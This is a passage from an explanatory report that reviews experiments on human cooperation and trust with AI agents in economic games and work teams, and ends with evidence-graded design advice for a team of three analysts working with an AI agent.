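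Some participants played the game themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents to play for them, or designed their own by setting its first contribution and how it would respond to the other players. In a final set of groups, three people played with three agents that earlier participants had designed.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents that people chose | 13 of 15 |
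| Six agents that people designed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Agents may help because people who appoint one have to plan for the whole game beforehand and cannot change course out of anger or fear. When people decide round by round, they may stop contributing if the others fall behind, for fear of being the only one contributing. One of the most popular agents contributed only if the other five players had given a total of 10 units or less in the previous round, so it made up for shortfalls instead of punishing them. In mixed groups, the human members could still react to each round, and these groups did hardly better than all-human groups.

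Groups of agents succeeded in 20 of 23 games and groups of people in 8 of 12. With so few games, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so it does not establish that delegation increases success. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the later journal version, likewise reports that delegation increased success and that the benefit was weaker in mixed groups. Even if the benefit is real, it may come from committing in advance rather than from using a machine. Researchers could test this by having people write down a plan and then follow it themselves.

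Most people who had used an agent said they would rather play the next game themselves, though fewer said so if they had designed the agent. In mixed groups that missed the target, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Nobody could see which players were agents, so people must have relied on a general belief that machines are selfish. A team that fails with an AI member could therefore wrongly blame the AI for the failure.

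### Trust and conversation in working teams

In teams that do something closer to ordinary work, people's trust in an AI colleague may depend on who else is on the team. Hedrih (2024), in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, describes two experiments by Georganta and Ulfert in which students were asked to imagine working for a smartphone company and to persuade its chief executive to fund a fitness app. The "AI" teammate was always a person trained to communicate like an AI. In one experiment, 494 people worked in pairs and reported more trust in a human teammate than in one they believed was an AI. In the other, 318 people worked in threes, and trust in human and AI members did not differ.

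In a group of three, people still have a human colleague to check the AI's suggestions with, which may make them less wary of it. But the experiments do not show that team size caused the difference in trust. The second had fewer than half as many teams as the first, so it was more likely to miss a gap in trust. It was also interesting mainly for a comparison between two separate groups of students, some in Germany and some in the Netherlands. To test the effect of team size, researchers would need to randomly assign people to pairs or threes within one experiment. In both experiments, teams performed equally well with human and supposed AI members, so lower trust did not noticeably harm the work.

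*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger study of how people work with a real AI. In October 2024, 2,234 people created advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit a finished advertisement. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterward, though 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

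People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. With an AI partner, the share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher, and the share that expressed feelings or built rapport was about 11 points lower. People also left more of the writing to the AI. It produced 58% of the text, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner, and people made 73% fewer edits themselves.

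Each person with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 advertisements, 50% more than the roughly 3.8 submitted by each person with a human partner. However, two people together submitted between seven and eight, more than a person and an AI did. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the results don't show how much the AI added to what one person could have done.

Other people rated the text of the human-AI advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI texts also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Better text brought slightly more clicks, but the AI's advantage in text was too small to make a visible difference overall. Newer models handle images much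 better than GPT-4o did, so the weakness in images may no longer apply.

Output per person can rise even if teamwork suffers. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a team-production experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which automated co-workers reduced team performance, trust and effort, even when the machine did its job better than a human. Ju and Aral saw no such harm, perhaps because a person who works alone with an agent has nobody else to coordinate with.

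Ju and Aral also found that human pairs who spent more of their messages on rapport and feelings submitted more advertisements, but they did not find this relationship when one partner was an AI. Friendly talk may help people coordinate, or pairs who were already working well may have been friendlier as a result. If friendly talk does help, people who get used to giving an agent brief instructions could coordinate less well with colleagues by speaking to them in the same way. To test whether that happens, researchers would need to put an agent in a team with at least two people and record how the people talk to each other.

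## Which design choices make people cooperate better with AI teammates?

How an AI agent behaves seems to matter more than how human it looks. In one large experiment, people cooperated about as much with a language model that balanced its own interests with theirs as they did with other people, but they took advantage of one that was always kind. Letting group members reward and punish one another also closed the gap between cooperation with AI and with people in one game. Giving agents faces or avatars has mostly had little effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from games between strangers, so applying it to real teams involves some guesswork.

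### An agent that is kind but not too kind

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 three personalities. They instructed the cooperative agent to care about its partner's earnings as well as its own, the selfish agent to care only about its own, and the fair agent to value both but put itself first. In spring 2024, 1,152 students at five Chinese universities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, each partner sent two messages to the other. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

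Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player earned 10. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore earned a student only 10 more points and left the partner with 60 fewer.

The table shows how students' cooperation with each agent differed from cooperation between humans. The figures are Cohen's d, which is almost identical to Hedges' g in groups of this size (144 people).

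| Agent | Students knew what their partner was | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Cooperative | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| Selfish | −0.97 | −0.46 |

Only the fair agent did about as well as a human. The small gaps in its row could be due to chance, but some machine penalty may remain. With known partners, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.12, which includes the gap of −0.16 that Dvorak and colleagues found with ChatGPT in the same kind of game.

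Unconditional kindness failed even though students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, so distrust cannot explain the failure. The agents kept their promises, but many students agreed to cooperate and then defected, which looks like the algorithm exploitation that Karpus and colleagues described. The cooperative agent also did much worse when students knew it was a machine, as one would expect if people feel freer to exploit machines.

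The payoffs cannot explain the fair agent's advantage either. If a partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 30 − 20p points more than cooperating. Defecting therefore gave students a slightly larger gain over cooperating when the agent sometimes defected than when it never did.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, students' guesses about how often other participants cooperated predicted their own cooperation better than any rating of their partner did. The students were paid for correct guesses. Those who had played with fair agents guessed highest, above even those who had played with humans. Students who had played with cooperative agents were split, apparently because some expected others to return the agent's cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. A fair agent may therefore make cooperation seem normal, while an agent that accepts any treatment may leave people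 unsure how they should behave.

The reported effect sizes imply that the fair agents broke about one in ten of their promises, compared with almost none for the cooperative agents and about seven in ten for the selfish ones. Experts who read the fair agents' written reasoning attributed most of the broken promises to caution about the partner's choice or to a wish to avoid an unequal result. Wang and colleagues think the broken promises helped because people respect partners who cooperate only as long as others do.

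The evidence for this is a curve in which human cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. But most agents that broke no promises were cooperative, and most that broke many were selfish, so the curve partly reflects the differences between the three personalities. The agents also saw the results of earlier rounds before they chose, so some of their defections may have been reactions to what people had done. To find out whether broken promises help, researchers would have to keep the personality and messages the same and vary only how often the agent breaks its promises.

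An agent that meets the same people repeatedly probably does not need to break promises. GPT-5.2 mostly kept its word in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games, and people who could chat with it still cooperated readily. It could respond to a defection in the next round, whereas the students in Wang and colleagues' study had a new partner by then.

The word "fair" in a prompt can produce different behaviour in different models. When Wang and colleagues simulated agents playing one another, agents prompted to be fair broke their promises more often if they were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than if they were based on GPT-4. Both models are now old, so a company would have to test the one it plans to use.

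### Rewards and punishments

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) changed what people could do to each other, rather than changing the agent, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. They had 1,988 Americans play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, players received 20 units to keep or put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Everyone in the game was human, but some participants read that their three partners were computer programs. Any difference between these participants and the rest therefore came from what they believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

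In some versions, members could pay 4 units after each round to give another member 12 units or take 12 away. The next table shows how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

| What members could do after each round | Gap in contributions, out of 20 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
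| Reward members | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish members | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish members | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions whether people thought their partners were humans or machines, but people still contributed less when they thought their partners were machines. This gap disappeared only when members could use both rewards and punishments. Compared with having only one, having both raised contributions by 1.8 units among people who thought their partners were machines. Among those who thought their partners were human, contributions fell by 1.0, a change that could be due to chance. If that fall was real, more than a third of the narrowing came from people cooperating less with humans.

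Makovi and colleagues offer what they call an exploratory explanation, which they looked for only after seeing the results. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing how little they could contribute and still earn rewards. They did not do this with supposed humans, or with supposed machines when punishment was also possible. The threat of punishment must have had most of the effect, because people used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish.

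The rewards were also unusually generous. If all four members rewarded each other, each paid 12 units and received 36, a gain of 24, compared with a gain of only 12 if everyone put everything into the pot. The researchers paid for the difference, and a company copying the scheme would have to do the same. Closing the gap also didn't maximize participants' earnings. Their average bonus was $4.21 with rewards alone and $3.83 when punishment was also available.

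In an exploratory comparison from this experiment, people who read that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in all-human groups, at least in the simplest version of the game. Mutzner and colleagues likewise found almost no effect of labelling one group member as an AI. The machine penalty in a shared task may therefore be small as long as most of those who benefit are human. However, these participants played in 2021 and 2022 and had to imagine a simple program rather than a modern language model.

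### Telling people what others approve of

A person who treats a bot fairly can earn other people's trust. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, examined this in five studies with 7,917 people. They created a miniature society of people and bots in which helpers could share money with beneficiaries, punishers could penalise helpers who refused, and trustors decided whom to trust.

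Dolan (2023) reports in *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* that people who shared with a bot gained trust, though less than people who shared with a human. Bots gained less trust by sharing than humans did. Punishers were less likely to penalise someone for refusing to share with a bot. These gains in trust generally increased when participants learned that most people approved of sharing. Bonnefon, one of the researchers, argues that telling people that norms are changing is better than making bots look human.

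The evidence is about how much trust people earn by following the norm. Earning more trust gives them a reason to share with bots, but the evidence does not show that they would share more. The participants were online workers, who tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than most people.

Telling people what others approve of may work better than telling them what is good for them. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people ignored advice that they would earn more by treating a bot as if it were human. That advice didn't mention what others would think of them. Wang and colleagues found that students followed their beliefs about other students, which also suggests that norms matter. However, none of these experiments compared the two kinds of message directly.

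Any such message has to be true, and it should probably describe what people approve of rather than what they do. When von Schenk and colleagues did not tell participants who received a machine's earnings, fewer than 15% of choices were generous. People who learned that figure might conclude that selfishness toward machines is normal.

### Warmth and competence

People trust an AI as much as a human if they believe it wants what is best for them. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's (2026) *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, 400 Americans played one round of a trust game with 10 tokens. Participants read in a short description that the other player was either a human or an AI agent, and either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. They also read that the player's skill at the game was rated 1 or 10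 out of 10.

Participants sent a warm AI about as many tokens as a warm human (6.32 and 6.31 on average), but they sent a self-interested AI fewer than a self-interested human (3.47 and 4.85). Warmth raised the amount sent by almost 3 tokens for an AI and about 1.5 for a human. Skill raised it by about 0.7 tokens, with no reliable difference between humans and AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that skill would matter more than warmth for an AI. They suggest that people especially fear machines with goals of their own.

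Differences in apparent warmth could help explain why some trust experiments find a gap between humans and machines and others find none. However, the evidence that warmth matters more for AI is only moderately strong (p = 0.04), and each token was worth only one penny. The description also strongly implied that participants would get money back, because a player who wants what is best for them should return some of it. The experiment therefore shows that people act on a statement about an agent's goals, but friendly phrases or a cheerful voice may not have the same effect.

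Warmth makes people more willing to rely on an agent, which helps a team whose members ignore good advice, but it does not stop them from leaving the work to the agent. Students in Wang and colleagues' study found the cooperative agent warm and trustworthy, yet exploited it. If a company describes an agent as working for its users when it really works for the company, the extra trust no longer reflects whose interests the agent serves.

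### Faces, voices and displays of feeling

Evidence is mixed on whether giving a machine a name, face or voice helps people work with it. The argument for these features is that people are used to working with people, so they should find such a machine easier to understand. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reviews research in which people reported more trust in an automated car when it had a name and a human voice. It also cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which human-like faces explained only about 2% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a g of just under 0.3. Many later experiments found no effect on behaviour, and participants in one found an industrial robot's face distracting.

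Carter and colleagues explain these mixed results with the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which holds that people trust a machine to the right degree when they can predict its mistakes. A human-like feature should therefore help only if it makes those mistakes easier to predict. Unlike a pleasant face, a doubtful tone of voice can do this.

In one experiment, students had to identify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. Its voice stayed at one pitch, rose and fell in pitch at random, or rose in pitch on the wrong parts of its answer and fell on the right parts.

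Carter and colleagues measured how well the 93 students in the analysis distinguished SAM's good advice from its bad advice. The score, called d′, is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. It averaged 4.5 with the informative voice, 2.2 with the random one and 2.1 with the monotone. The random voice sounded more human than the monotone but did not help students judge the advice any better. SAM's appearance made no difference either (3.1 with the robot and 2.9 with the lens), but this was a weak test because students did not rate the robot as more human-like than the lens.

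SAM's informative voice rose in pitch exactly when SAM was wrong. No real system could match this, because a system that detected its own errors so reliably could correct them. The benefit would be smaller with a language model that is sometimes confident and wrong. Students in this group had also practised telling the two tones apart before they began. On Carter and colleagues' theory, a written warning should work as well as a tone of voice, but they did not compare the two.

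Facial expressions can convey information too. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had business students play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a character that showed joy and guilt. The character always defected first and then played tit for tat, though some students thought another person controlled it. In the cooperative version, it smiled when both players cooperated and looked guilty after taking advantage of the student. The competitive version reversed these reactions.

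Students cooperated 69% of the time with cooperative faces and 55% with competitive ones. With identical cooperative faces, students who thought they were playing with a person cooperated 73% of the time, and those who thought they were playing with a computer cooperated 64% of the time. de Melo and colleagues conclude that people are biased against machines that show emotion, but their data are too weak to establish this. The analysis included only 84 of the 126 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from about 7 points more cooperation with the computer to 25 points more with the person.

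The facial expressions probably increased cooperation because they helped people predict what the character would do next. An AI agent can give people the same information by stating its plans, without pretending to feel guilty.

### Gender and rank

A female label can increase cooperation with a bot, but it does so by drawing on stereotypes. In the experiment by Bazazi et al., people cooperated 55% of the time with bots labelled female, 40% with those labelled male and 48.5% with those that did not identify with a gender. The order was the same for human partners (62%, 39% and 49%). In 82% of defections against partners labelled male, people expected the partner to defect too. That share was 51% for partners labelled female, and in the remaining cases people were exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate.

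Giving an agent a female name might raise cooperation by about six points compared with giving it no gender, but it might also attract exploitation and possibly reinforce attitudes that hurt women on the same team. The female label was also the only one for which people reliably treated human and bot partners differently. When partners had no gender, people treated humans and bots almost identically, so there is little reason to give an agent a gender.

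An agent's rank may affect whether people take its advice, but the evidence is poor. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people holding a rank of two stars guided simulated aircraft with help from an agent wearing one, two or three stars. The odds that they accepted a recommendation were 1.56 times as high when it came from a one-star agent as from a three-star agent. If people accepted 20% of a superior's recommendations, for example, they would accept about 28% of a subordinate's. Participants also accepted more advice from human-like agents than from machine-like ones, and blamed senior human-like agents more than junior ones.

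The stars may not have conveyed rank, because participants did not see three-star agents as more leader-like than one-star agents. Gall and Stanton therefore advise caution about these results. Their analysis also covers 8,195 decisions by only 31 people and does not appear to account for some people being more trusting than others, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

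### Three analysts and an AI agent

Suppose Ruth, Paul and Nina produce market reports with an AI agent and share a bonus. Each hour of careful work adds $40 to the bonus pool. If the company counts the agent as a fourth member and keeps the agent's quarter of the pool, an extra hour earns Ruth $10 and her two colleagues $20 between them. If she values a dollar for a colleague as much as 25 cents for herself, the hour is worth $15 to her. If the company instead divides the pool among the three people, the hour earns her $13.33 and her colleagues $26.67, so it is worth $20 to her.

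The analysts should therefore be the ones who visibly benefit from the agent's work. If the company insists on giving the agent a share, it should at least name a person who receives that share. In the example, if Ruth cares as much about that person as about a colleague, the hour would be worth $17.50 to her.

At the start, the manager should tell the team that the agent is an AI, whose interests it serves, where its share of the bonus goes and which tasks it often gets wrong. The manager could also ask each analyst privately whether people should keep doing their part when an agent could cover for them. If all three say yes, telling them so would make the norm clear. The manager should report only a unanimous answer, because with three people any other result could reveal who disagreed.

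Suppose Ruth stops checking her figures because the agent catches her mistakes. An agent that quietly does her checking for her acts like the cooperative agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment. An agent that stops working on the report would punish Paul and Nina as well, because all three share the bonus. A better rule is for the agent to announce in advance that it will check figures only after their author has checked them. If Ruth skips her check, the agent keeps its word by sending her figures back, continuing the others' work, and helping her again as soon as she does her part.

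The agent should overlook a first lapse, because Ruth may have been ill or misunderstood the task. The manager, not the agent, should decide whether anyone loses money, since the agent's records could be wrong and Ruth needs someone to appeal to.

The table shows how far researchers have tested each piece of advice. "Games" means experiments with simple choices for money, and "teams" means several people working on a task with a machine.

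| Recommendation | Status | Main evidence and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Name a person who receives the agent's share | Tested in games | Von Schenk and colleagues found more sharing, but in single decisions |
| Divide the whole bonus among the people | Inferred | Follows from the arithmetic if people care about their colleagues' pay |
| Say truthfully whose interests the agent serves | Tested in games | Samson and Zaleskiewicz used one round and tiny stakes |
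| Make the agent's help depend on people doing their part | Tested in games | Wang and colleagues tested pairs, not groups |
| Announce the rule, keep promises and forgive a first lapse | Inferred | GPT-5.2 mostly kept its word in Anwar and Georgalos's games, but nobody tested the whole rule |
| Let members give each other small rewards | Tested in games | Makovi and colleagues paid for rewards worth three times their cost |
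| Tell members that their colleagues approve of fair treatment | Tested in games | Makovi and colleagues measured trust, not effort |
| Have the agent mark doubtful results | Inferred | Carter and colleagues tested one person with one aid that signalled its errors perfectly |
| Have the agent admit its mistakes to the group | Tested in teams | Traeger and colleagues found more conversation but did not report better work |
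| Give the agent no gender | Tested in games | Bazazi et al. tested labels in the United Kingdom only |
| Present the agent as a junior colleague | Inferred | Gall and Stanton's participants may not have noticed its rank |

The table deliberately omits fines. They helped close the gap in a game where people thought all their partners were machines, but a team with three humans and one agent may have little gap to close. Fines could also cause resentment among colleagues who have to keep working together.

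A company with many teams that include an AI agent could test the most important design choice by randomly giving some teams an agent that always helps and others an agent that expects people to do their part. It should compare the hours people put in and the errors that reach clients, as well as how much people like the agent. If the difference between the two groups were as large as the one between the cooperative agent and a human in Wang and colleagues' experiment (about half a standard deviation), the company would need nearly 60 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
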